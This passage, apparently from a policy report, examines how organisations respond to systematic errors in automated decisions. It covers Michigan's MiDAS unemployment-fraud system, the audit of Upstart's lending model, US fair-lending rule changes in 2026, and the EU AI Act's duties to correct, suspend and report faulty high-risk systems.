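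Outside investigations confirmed the faults only after the shutdown. In September 2015 a US Department of Labor official told Moffet-Massey that an automated system was not allowed to determine fraud. Moffet-Massey replied that the agency had found no such limit in the regulations. In November the department formally reported that the practice violated federal law, and criticised income spreading and the questionnaires. In April 2016 the Auditor General found that the agency needed to do more to obtain supporting information and explain its accusations.

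Switching off the automatic findings was a partial pause, since MiDAS kept running and trained staff took over the fraud decisions. This probably delayed penalties for some real fraud, but it was much safer than switching off a diagnostic model, because fraud penalties are rarely urgent. The agency was already pursuing claims that were years old and could have waited a few more months for proper wage records.

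### What the review found

The agency began its review with cases that the computer had decided alone. In December 2016 Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the findings examined so far were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) put the number of cases behind that figure at 22,427. The 93% rate is still the best-known statistic about MiDAS, but the final rate was lower. The next table combines the early figures with an interim count from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and the final results from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

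| Count | How the agency decided the cases | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016, partial | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017, partial | Some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, final | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply, because not replying does not prove intent. The Talent Investment Agency, which oversaw the unemployment agency, said that in most of the reversed cases people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. This is hard to reconcile with the interim count for cases with staff involvement. Income spreading accounted for 72% of those reversals, and averaged wages cannot establish that someone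 was overpaid in a particular week.

The line between the two types of case is also uncertain. By the final count, the computer alone decided 64% of the cases reviewed, but the agency had estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud findings might have come from what the *Zynda* plaintiffs called "auto-adjudication". The case of another plaintiff, Hyon Pak, shows how such a gap can arise. An employee entered his old answers and opened the investigation. About four hours later, an automatic batch process closed it with a finding of fraud, but one examiner swore that she had decided the case herself.

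### Whether a human reviewer was enough

The fraud findings had a positive predictive value, the measure used for the sepsis alert, of about 15% when the computer decided alone and 56% when an investigator was involved. The investigators' work may not explain all of the difference, because they would have had to drop most of the unsound accusations. If the agency had referred cases to them at random, 15 of every 100 accusations would have been sound and 85 unsound. Even if the investigators dropped only unsound ones, they would have had to drop about 73 of the 85 to raise the sound share to 56%.

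But the agency did not refer cases at random. If it sent investigators the cases with the strongest evidence, the investigators could have approved every accusation and still had a lower reversal rate. The review does not show whether this happened, because it covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty and so left out any accusation an investigator rejected.

Even on the favourable reading, human involvement was not a sufficient safeguard, since 44% of the findings that investigators handled were reversed on review. In the interim count, about a third of all staff-involved cases reviewed were reversed because of income spreading, and only 13% were reversed for any other reason. Staff could apply the same logic trees as the computer and often worked from the same averaged wages. Reviewers who use the same evidence and rules tend to repeat the same mistake, however carefully they work.

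Michigan later passed a law that bars the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency from finding fraud without human verification, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The terms of the *Zynda* settlement, reached in February 2017, probably do more to prevent a repeat, because reviewers need weekly wages and the claimant's own explanation to catch some errors. According to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the settlement requires it to obtain wage records that it can match to particular weeks, send fraud findings by post as well as email, and delay collection while an appeal is pending.

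The district court noted that income spreading, or averaging wages, is not inherently a problem when an agency is investigating a possible overpayment. It was unfair here because the agency treated the resulting discrepancies as proof.

### What switching it off did not repair

The shutdown stopped new automatic findings but did not cancel the old ones. The agency collected $5,983.71 from another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, by seizing her tax refund and taking money from her wages until July 2016, nearly a year after the shutdown. In January 2017 it asked a bankruptcy court not to cancel Cahoo's debt, arguing that she had committed fraud. It reversed the fraud finding about a month later.

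By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. Bauserman had recovered his money in 2015, but he and other claimants wanted compensation for the violation of their rights. The state argued that they had sued too late and could not claim damages. The Michigan Supreme Court had earlier decided that the six-month time limit ran from the first seizure of a person's property. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), it ruled that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights if no other adequate remedy existed.

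The parties announced a $20 million settlement that October, and a judge approved it in January 2024. Because of the time limit, the settlement covered only people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), lawyers identified 8,205 eligible people, of whom 3,206 filed claims. Every claimant was due more than the state had seized from them, and 969 were also to receive a hardship award, averaging $4,131, for events such as bankruptcy or eviction.

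The federal lawsuit brought by Cahoo and others shows that ordinary litigation can be poorly suited to a systematic error. The district court found "strong evidence" that MiDAS's procedures were unconstitutional, but refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected because their cases differed. Some people had never received a notice, others had received a confusing one, and only some had been subject to income spreading. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining claims against them. It reasoned that the agency had sent these plaintiffs notices and offered them appeals before taking any money, and that no earlier case had clearly established that this was inadequate.

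Refunds also came too late to prevent some of the harm. According to the Sixth Circuit's earlier ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), Cahoo alleged that the agency rejected her new benefits claim in 2015 because of the fraud finding, and that she was then evicted for not paying her rent, two years before any refund.

### What a duty to reopen past decisions would involve

A duty to reopen past decisions would require an organisation that finds a systematic error to look for everyone the error affected, including people who never complained. Michigan eventually did this, but only after a lawsuit and pressure from Congress and federal officials. Michigan's experience suggests what the duty should include.

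The organisation would first need records of how it reached each decision. For MiDAS, these would show whether an employer had supplied weekly wages, whether the claimant had replied, and what each member of staff had done. With such records, the agency could have listed every finding that rested on averaged wages as soon as it recognised the problem. Pak's case illustrates why a log with only an employee's name beside a case is not enough.

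It should then suspend the effects of the suspect decisions while it reviews them. For Michigan, that would have meant halting wage deductions and tax seizures in August 2015 for everyone in the affected groups. The state might have lost some money that people really owed, but it could have resumed collection later, and it was better able to wait than a family that could not pay its rent.

The review also needs a rule for cases where the evidence no longer exists. Michigan reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, but employers often did not. This must have cleared some people who had hidden earnings. It was still the fairer choice, because the agency had accused claimants without the evidence and they could not easily supply it years later.

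The organisation has to tell people the result, and it cannot rely on the contact details that failed the first time. In October 2016 the agency posted Mendyk a new decision, but the letter came back as undeliverable. In spring 2017, while the wider review was under way, she and Cole each signed a bankruptcy settlement admitting fraud. Those admissions may have been true, but people under financial pressure may also admit to fraud they did not commit. A thorough review would therefore have to cover what courts and other agencies did on the basis of each decision. Time limits for compensation would work better if they started when the organisation told people about the error. Michigan's limit ran from the first seizure, so it excluded many of the people whose money the state had taken earliest.

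The main objections to reviewing past decisions are that it takes a lot of work and that people and institutions need to be able to treat old decisions as settled at some point. Michigan's staff had to review 62,784 cases. An organisation can reduce the work by reversing a whole group of decisions at once when the fault invalidates all of them, as Michigan did with the findings based on a failure to respond. It can also start with people who are still losing money. For a small error with trivial consequences, a notice inviting people to ask for a review may be enough.

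Reopening decisions is harder with a learned model, because no written rule identifies the people affected. The organisation would have to store the inputs and model version behind each decision, run a corrected model on the same inputs, and look for results that change. Retraining also changes some answers that were right, so the organisation could use the comparison to choose which cases to re-examine, but not to decide them.

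## Upstart's lending model: an audit of a system that kept changing

Updates also make outside audits harder, because a company may replace its model while auditors are still testing it. This happened at Upstart, a US company that uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans. Auditors identified a variant of the model that would probably have narrowed a gap in approvals between Black and White applicants, but by then Upstart had moved to a newer version.

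Upstart runs a lending marketplace for more than 100 banks and credit unions. Its core model estimates the chance that an applicant will default and the chance that they will repay early, which costs the lender interest. Upstart combines the two into a forecast of the loan's cash flow, which it uses to decide whether to offer a loan and at what rate. Upstart (2025) reports that it processed 91% of its loans in the third quarter of 2025 with no human involvement on its side.

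### The agreement with two advocacy groups

Upstart's model used information about applicants' education as well as their credit records. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged people who had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. A group of senators and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, also raised concerns. Upstart, the Center and the Fund then agreed in December 2020 to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of its four public reports, describes this history.

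Before any testing began, Upstart changed its model to group colleges by their graduates' average incomes instead of their students' average admission test scores. It adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group had the same average as the rest.

The first report, in April 2021, covered the law and the background. The second, that November, explained the tests and gave early results. The third followed in September 2022 and the fourth in March 2024.

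### Comparing approval rates

The monitor began with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by a comparison group's. If a lender approves 400 of 1,000 White applicants (40%) and 160 of 500 Black applicants (32%), the ratio is 32 / 40 = 0.80. The monitor investigated further if a ratio was below 0.90 and chance was an unlikely explanation. In this example, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. With a tenth as many applicants, the same gap could easily be due to chance.

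Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third report, found that the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in the first and third quarters of 2021 and again in the first quarter of 2022. Women had somewhat lower approval rates in the first quarters of both years, as did Hispanic applicants in 2022, but their ratios did not fall below 0.90. The public reports omit the exact figures as commercially sensitive, so readers can't tell whether the ratio for Black applicants was nearer 0.89 or 0.60. The monitor also had to estimate applicants' race.

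Black, Hispanic and female applicants also received somewhat higher interest rates, but the differences were too small to meet the monitor's threshold for further review. An Upstart executive later went further than this finding, saying in a joint statement published by Upstart (2024) that the monitor had confirmed the model "does not lead to pricing disparities".

A low ratio does not prove that a model is making systematic errors, because approval rates can differ between groups even if every forecast of default is sound. The monitor deliberately did not adjust for differences in applicants' finances, since even a legitimate criterion may have a less harmful substitute. Relman Colfax says it often finds such a gap in approval rates for at least one group when it tests other lenders' models.

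Upstart separately tests whether the model predicts more defaults for a group than actually occur, which comes closer to detecting a systematic error. But both this test and the training data cover only people who received loans, so the next version learns nothing from applicants the model wrongly rejected.

### Inputs that stand in for race

US law forbids lenders to use race, or a close proxy for it, in a credit model. A close proxy is an input that improves the model's predictions solely or largely because it is correlated with race. (A proxy target, by contrast, is the quantity a model predicts.) Suppose a model uses the first digit of an applicant's postcode. The digit is probably acting as a proxy for race if it helps to predict default when Black and White applicants are pooled, but not within either group. If it also helps within each group, it probably carries some other information.

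The monitor found no sign that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin or sex. Age was harder to judge because some inputs could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older. This is common in credit models, since many inputs measure lengths of time, such as how long someone has had a credit account. The monitor did not find that these inputs were useful mainly because of their link with age. It still recommended limiting some of them further, and Upstart agreed. A lender can do this, for example, by treating every account older than ten years as ten years old.

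These tests examined inputs one at a time, but a machine-learning model also combines them. Two inputs that each predict race poorly may predict it fairly well together, and the monitor's method could not detect such combinations. Relman Colfax therefore did not rule out hidden proxies.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

The approval gap mattered legally because, under the doctrine of disparate impact, a policy can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody meant to discriminate. A lender can defend a policy that disadvantages one group by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, but the defence fails if another policy would serve that need with a smaller gap. For a credit model, such a policy is called a less discriminatory alternative.

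To look for one, the monitor's team used software to retrain Upstart's model many times, leaving out different inputs each time and varying the settings that control how the model learns. They measured each candidate's accuracy and approval ratios. Two inputs often carry much the same information about repayment, but one differs more between racial groups, so dropping that one may narrow the gap with little loss of accuracy. The monitor would not recommend a candidate that created a new gap for another group or made an existing one significantly worse.

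Upstart measures accuracy with an error score that covers both default and early repayment. A lower score is better, and the formula is secret. The monitor rejected most candidates because they raised the score too much or did not improve the ratios. It focused on two, which it called Model 2 and Model 4.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
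| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, and at least 0.90 |
| Number of loans accepted | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Lenders' and investors' expected profit | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |
| Ability to predict default | About the same | Worse |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2. Model 2 predicted default about as well as Upstart's model, so its lower overall accuracy seems to have come mainly from its forecasts of early repayment. This is reassuring for borrowers, since a fairer model would help them little if it approved them for loans they could not repay.

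The profit figures are less certain than they look because they depend on Upstart's own forecasts being exactly right. On an earlier set of loans, all three models predicted more defaults than occurred. If they also overestimated defaults among the applicants Upstart rejected, lending to some of those applicants would have been more profitable than the table shows.

### The update that overtook the audit

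Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished this analysis. Model 2 was a variant of the old version, so installing it would have returned Upstart to outdated technology. The monitor did not recommend it, and did not complete its last check, on whether Model 2 predicted risk less accurately for some groups than for others.

The comparison of approval ratios used 100,000 people who applied in the first quarter of 2021, about a year and a half before the third report appeared. Part of the delay came from the arrangements for protecting Upstart's confidential data. Relman Colfax writes that these arrangements made the testing much slower than a company's internal tests or a regulator's confidential ones.

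The gap in approvals appeared in data from three separate quarters over a year, outlasting the proposed remedy. An audit of an old version can therefore still show where to look in a new one. But a less discriminatory alternative is a specific set of inputs and settings, so after an update someone has to repeat the search and remeasure the loss of accuracy.

A lending model becomes less accurate as the economy changes if it isn't updated, and the audit lasted more than three years. So rather than have Upstart freeze its model until the audit was over, the monitor recommended that it repeat the tests and the search whenever it updated the model. This resembles the agreed update plans for medical devices, except that no regulator had to approve the tests. Upstart adopted most of the procedure, including a test for disparate impact before every update.

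Moving the tests inside the company solves the timing problem but makes them harder for outsiders to check. Upstart told the monitor that it had developed a better search method, in which a second model tests the first for disparities and feeds back corrections during training. The monitor did not verify this claim before its work ended. Citing the cost, Upstart planned to use the new method to narrow approval gaps only when a ratio fell below 0.80, and to use an older method when it was between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor recommended using the new method in both cases.

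### How much accuracy to give up

The two sides never agreed on how much accuracy a lender should give up to narrow a gap. Both accepted that a model's error score is uncertain, but they handled the uncertainty differently.

Upstart tests a model by dividing its past loans into parts, training the model on all but one part and measuring the error on the part left out. It repeats this until each part has been left out once. An invented example with five parts shows how the two methods can reach opposite conclusions.

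| Part held back | Error of current model | Error of alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 | 985 | 5 |
| 2 | 990 | 994 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,006 | 6 |
| 4 | 1,010 | 1,014 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,020 | 1,026 | 6 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |

The monitor looked at how much the current model's score varies. In this example, the standard error of the model's average score is about 7 points, so a repeat of the test with different loans would give an average between 993 and 1,007 about two times in three. The alternative's average of 1,005 falls inside that range, so the monitor would accept it. It reasoned that by using the current model, Upstart had already decided that any performance within that range was good enough.

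Upstart looked at the differences in accuracy. The alternative is worse on every part, by 4 to 6 points, and the standard error of the average difference is less than half a point. The loss is small but almost certainly real, so Upstart would reject the alternative.

Upstart's method is the better way to find out which model is more accurate, because it tests both models on the same easy and difficult loans. The monitor replied that a real difference can be too small to matter. In one experiment, Relman Colfax trained two simplified models on older loans. The fairer one was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. The experiment was flawed because the team had used some of the later data to choose which inputs to drop.

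Upstart generally considers a one-point improvement enough to justify an update, which suggests that a loss of 4.8 points would matter to it. Upstart argued that it depends on lenders and investors who care a great deal about accuracy and could take their money elsewhere.

The monitor's range is also an odd standard for deciding what matters, because it narrows with more testing. It was 10 points on either side with five parts, but would have been about 5 with the 15 or more test results that Upstart normally uses. Model 2 fell within both ranges, but only just within the narrower one. With enough testing, almost any alternative would fail, even if its effect on the business were trivial.

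But Upstart's standard also has a serious weakness. A company chooses its current model because it scores best, so nearly every alternative will score worse. If the standard allows no drop in score, the company can search diligently before every update and never adopt an alternative. Relman Colfax warned that such testing risks becoming "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its approach could still produce substantial improvements, but the monitor did not verify this.

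It would be better to agree in advance how large a loss would matter, as Dolin and colleagues recommend for hospitals. Some lenders already do this. If they would keep using a model after its accuracy had slipped by 5%, they also accept a fairer alternative that is up to 5% less accurate. The right figure will differ between lenders, but it should depend on how the loss affects the lender's finances and its borrowers, not on the number of test runs.

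No court had ruled on a directly comparable case, and the monitor accepted that a judge might side with Upstart. Upstart also proposed a separate programme offering lower rates in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, but the monitor and the advocacy groups decided they could not endorse it. The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement.

### The tightening of 2025

Eighteen months later, Upstart's model tightened lending more than the company wanted. In the third quarter of 2025, Upstart received more than 2 million applications, up over 30% from the previous quarter. But its conversion rate, the share of genuine rate requests that end in a loan, fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. The model had approved fewer people, raised some interest rates and reduced some loan sizes.

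The cause was a rise in economic warning signs, according to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The company's index of the risk the economy adds to lending rose modestly in July and August, then fell back. Borrowers were also repaying early more often, which reduces the interest a loan earns and leads the model to charge more.

Upstart's chief executive, Dave Girouard, said in the earnings release that the platform was "performing exactly as designed", but during the call he said the model was "maybe overreacting". Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, said the tightening partly reflected real volatility but was "also a function of our model design and sampling variance".

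These statements are compatible, because the fault may lie in the design, as it did in the health-needs algorithm. Upstart wanted its model to react quickly to changes in repayment, including changes within small groups such as federal employees. But figures for small groups are noisy. If 4% of borrowers in a group normally miss a payment each month, chance alone will often move the figure to 3.4% or 4.6% in a sample of 1,000. A model that treats 4.6% as a sign that the group has become riskier will reject people or charge them more when the group's risk hasn't changed.

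Upstart had changed its calibration method (the way it adjusts forecasts to match recent repayments) while it kept lending. Nobody seems to have considered a pause, and Girouard said that "we don't overrule the model". Gu expected the new method to halve the unwanted monthly swings in conversion, but did not explain how it worked. The usual way to reduce such swings is to average over more borrowers or a longer period, which also delays the response to a real downturn.

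If the conversion rate had stayed at 23.9%, Upstart would have arranged about 69,000 more loans that quarter. The true effect may be closer to 58,000, because the company had just started counting home loan enquiries, which could account for up to half a percentage point of the fall. Some of the missing borrowers probably declined a worse offer instead of being rejected, and some of those rejected might have defaulted. Girouard argued that overreacting is better than underreacting, which is true for the investors whose money is at risk but less so for a creditworthy applicant who needed the loan.

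Loans totalled about $2.9 billion, below the $3.3 billion that analysts expected, and Upstart's shares opened 14.8% lower the next day, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies found the company's explanation confusing and at odds with the wider market.

Tightening can also widen the relative gap between groups. In the earlier example, the lender approved 40% of White applicants and 32% of Black applicants. If both rates fall by six percentage points, to 34% and 26%, the ratio drops from 0.80 to 0.76. Upstart's quarterly results do not include approvals by race, so investors could see that lending fell but not whether the gap widened. Lost revenue gives a company an immediate reason to investigate, whereas the 2021 approval gap became known because two advocacy groups had pressed for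 an audit.

### What US federal rules require in late 2026

Federal agencies no longer ask lenders to run the kind of search that produced Model 2. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies the main law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, through a rule called Regulation B. The old version recognised disparate impact. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a new version, in force since 21 July, which states that the Act creates no liability for disparate impact (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the bureau received opposed the change (count from Orrick, *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions*, 2026).

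Other agencies have taken similar steps. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its guidance and postponed upcoming fair-lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. In August the Federal Trade Commission announced it would "no longer pursue disparate-impact claims in any context". The FTC argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits only intentional discrimination and never gave the agency the power to bring such claims.

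Intentional discrimination is still illegal under federal law, so a lender cannot use race or a close proxy for it. The monitor looked for this fault in Upstart's model and did not find it. It did find an approval gap, but the federal agencies no longer pursue that kind of disparity. The CFPB may now pay less attention to proxies as well, because it says it is focusing on direct evidence of intentional discrimination, and a statistical test of a model's inputs may not count as direct evidence.

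The new rule also restricts the kind of programme that Upstart proposed as a compromise. NCLC, a consumer law organisation, writes that the rule practically ends for-profit lenders' ability to offer special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. In August seven federal agencies withdrew a 2022 statement that had encouraged such programmes, according to the credit union regulator NCUA (2026).

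The position could change again, because courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). On 29 October two organisations sued in a federal court in Massachusetts to overturn the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Their lawyers include the Legal Defense Fund, which helped set up the Upstart monitorship. The lawsuit was the second to challenge the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). Mortgages are also covered by the Fair Housing Act, which the CFPB's rule does not alter. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims.

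### Who looks for an approval gap now

State governments have taken over part of the work. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has had its own disparate-impact rules since late 2025. The mortgage industry has sued to stop them (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). A national lender may still test its model for approval gaps because some states require it to justify them, and it could use a fairer model built for one state in the others too.

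Elsewhere, the search depends largely on lenders. Some will keep looking, because a model that rejects creditworthy people loses them business and because a later administration could restore the old rule. But lenders also have a reason not to look, because finding a gap and doing nothing about it creates evidence for a future lawsuit.

Mortgage lenders have to report data on individual loans, including borrowers' race, and researchers can search the published records for racial disparities. Personal loans have no equivalent records, so an outside auditor needs the lender's cooperation. Relman Colfax suspected that many companies would not have shared as much as Upstart did. In 2024, Relman Colfax, Upstart and both advocacy groups jointly recommended creating such records for personal loans and giving researchers secure access to confidential lending data.

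## What the rules require when a fault is found: the EU AI Act and US guidance

A US bank that finds a systematic error in its loan-scoring model can largely decide for itself whether to keep using the model. Under the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, lenders and hospitals will have to stop using a high-risk AI system and tell the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. In July 2026 the EU postponed this duty until December 2027 for lending and August 2028 for medical devices.

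### Which systems count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding who receives public benefits and helping judges research the law. Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices. An AI device is high-risk if its product law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, as is usual for diagnostic software.

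Trading algorithms are not on the list of sensitive uses, so a fault like Knight Capital's would come under the trading rules instead. Research tools for law firms are not on the list either, because its entry on justice covers only courts and similar bodies. The list does cover public benefits, and Michigan's MiDAS decided claims for them, but it followed rules that people had written. The Act's preamble excludes systems based only on such rules, so the Act probably wouldn't have applied to MiDAS. But the boundary between AI and rule-based systems isn't sharp. The law that amended the Act in 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes "symbolic AI and expert systems" among the types of AI that outside assessors may check.

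### The provider may correct a system without pausing it

The European Commission's text of *Article 20* sets out the provider's main duty. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers.

Under the EU AI Act, withdrawing a system means stopping its supply to new customers. Recalling it means getting it back from existing customers or taking it out of use there. Correcting a system while it stays in place is a separate option under the Act, but the FDA would count it as a recall.

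The words "as appropriate" leave the first choice to the provider, and the article does not require the provider to pause the system while looking for the cause. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause immediately and inform the authorities. It must work with the deployer that reported the problem, which makes sense because the deployer usually has the patients' or borrowers' later records.

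### The deployer must suspend use

Deployers have less freedom under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*. If a deployer has reason to think that a high-risk system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities "without undue delay", and it "shall suspend the use of that system".

The deployer does not need proof or a known cause before acting. Knight's staff had no comparable instruction when their router began sending unwanted orders. The article makes no exception for a hospital or bank whose fallback is worse than the faulty system. It also does not specify whether a hospital could suspend a model for dialysis patients only, or what evidence the hospital would need before restarting it.

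The Act's definition of risk may weaken the duty. It comes from an EU product safety law, under which a product presents a risk if its potential for harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. A sepsis model that misses some patients would not automatically present a risk, because all sepsis models miss some. A hospital could argue that a model's errors are acceptable if doctors would miss more patients without it. That argument would be much harder to make for a model that fails almost everyone in one group.

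Together, Articles 20 and 26 can also require a wider pause than either does alone. Suppose a provider discovers that its model underestimates how ill dialysis patients are and decides to correct it while leaving it in use. The provider must tell the hospitals that use the model. Each hospital then has reason to think that the model presents a risk, so it must suspend use. A breach that endangers nobody, such as incomplete paperwork, would not lead to these suspensions.

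### Monitoring after sale

These duties apply only after someone has found the fault. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The deployer must also monitor the system, but "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions mention only overall sensitivity, a hospital can follow them and still miss a fault in one group of patients.

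The 2026 amendment made the plan more flexible by making the Commission's planned standard template for all providers voluntary. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish the template and guidance, which leaves lenders' suppliers three months before the high-risk rules apply to them. A plan tailored to one product could be better than a standard form, but it could also omit the statistical details that make monitoring useful, such as the number of confirmed cases needed in each group.

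Missing data on sensitive characteristics makes bias harder to detect. Upstart's monitor, for example, had to estimate applicants' race. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health, but the amendment adds Article 4a, which allows providers and deployers to use such data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends. Deletion protects the people concerned, but the organisation may need the same data to check whether the next model update has brought the bias back. The article allows deployers to make such checks but does not require any.

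### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. The Act's definition, which the draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) repeats, covers any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

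The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or probably did. The European Commission's text of *Article 73* also sets final deadlines, which normally run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Kind of incident | Latest time to report |
|---|---|
| Serious incidents in general | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days |
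| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |

A widespread infringement is roughly a breach of the law that harms people in several EU countries. The two-day limit could therefore apply to many systematic errors in shared models, such as a credit model that unlawfully disadvantages the same group in every country where lenders use it. Two days is very little time to confirm a statistical finding, but the provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

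The definition suits some systematic errors better than others. A regulator can recognise discrimination by comparing results across a whole group. Harm to health is usually noticed one patient at a time, so the duty to report it has the same weakness as the FDA's database.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It does not have to wait for their permission, and the wording covers investigations, not every repair. Still, a provider that retrains a faulty model before telling anyone risks destroying evidence of what caused the fault.

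The safest course is probably to save an exact copy of the old version, including its thresholds, the code that prepares its inputs and the inputs themselves. Investigators could then reproduce the error after the provider has changed the live system. Switching the system off also preserves it, as long as nobody deletes the records.

### The Commission's guidance on incidents

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September, nearly eight weeks late. Companies could comment until 7 November, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The Commission does not seem to have published a final version.

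The delay does little immediate harm, because no company has to report yet. But hospitals and lenders will have to agree with their suppliers on who monitors for incidents and who contacts whom, and they will want to know how the Commission interprets an "indirect" link between a system and a harm. For example, if a model scores a scan as normal and a doctor then overlooks a tumour, both the model and the doctor contributed to the mistake.

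### What the authorities can order

National authorities can intervene under Article 79 if the provider and deployer do too little. An authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority must order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it. The European Commission's text of *Article 79* allows the company at most 15 working days, or less if the relevant product law sets a shorter limit.

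If the company does not take adequate action in that time, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries must take suitable measures too. The process can be slow because the 15 working days begin only after the evaluation, which has no deadline. Fifteen working days may be too short to collect new data, retrain a learned model and test it properly, so disabling the model may be the only way to meet the deadline.

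Under the European Commission's text of *Article 82*, an authority can also require corrective measures for a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. A compliance check might have found nothing wrong with the health-needs algorithm, for example, which worked as its makers specified.

The 2026 amendment gave some of this work to the AI Office, part of the Commission. The office supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and it will receive incident reports for the high-risk ones. Other authorities remain responsible for systems that regulated financial institutions supply and for medical devices.

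### Special treatment for medical devices and banks

Makers of medical devices must already report serious incidents under the EU's device law, which has similar deadlines, so the AI Act requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If an AI device misses a stroke and the patient dies, the maker reports the death under the device law. If the device works much worse for one ethnic group, the maker may have to report under the AI Act as well. The device law also requires makers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefits and risks. This duty is well suited to systematic errors, but it relies on someone recording the incidents.

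Article 20, the provider's duty to correct or recall, may become narrower for medical devices. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product laws already give equal or better protection, and it can limit the matching duties in the AI Act. It can limit Article 20 but not Article 26, so a hospital would still have to suspend use of a risky device.

A country's financial supervisor normally enforces the Act for banks, under a provision quoted in *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*, a legal commentary (Pehlivan, Forg and Valcke, 2024). A bank that follows EU financial law on internal governance also counts as meeting the AI Act's monitoring duty. This avoids two sets of paperwork, but governance rules written to keep banks solvent may not lead a bank to check for wrongly rejected applicants. The exemption mentions only monitoring, so a bank that discovers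 a risk would still have to suspend the model.

Banks that build their own models have the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. If other EU laws already require them to make equivalent reports, the AI Act requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

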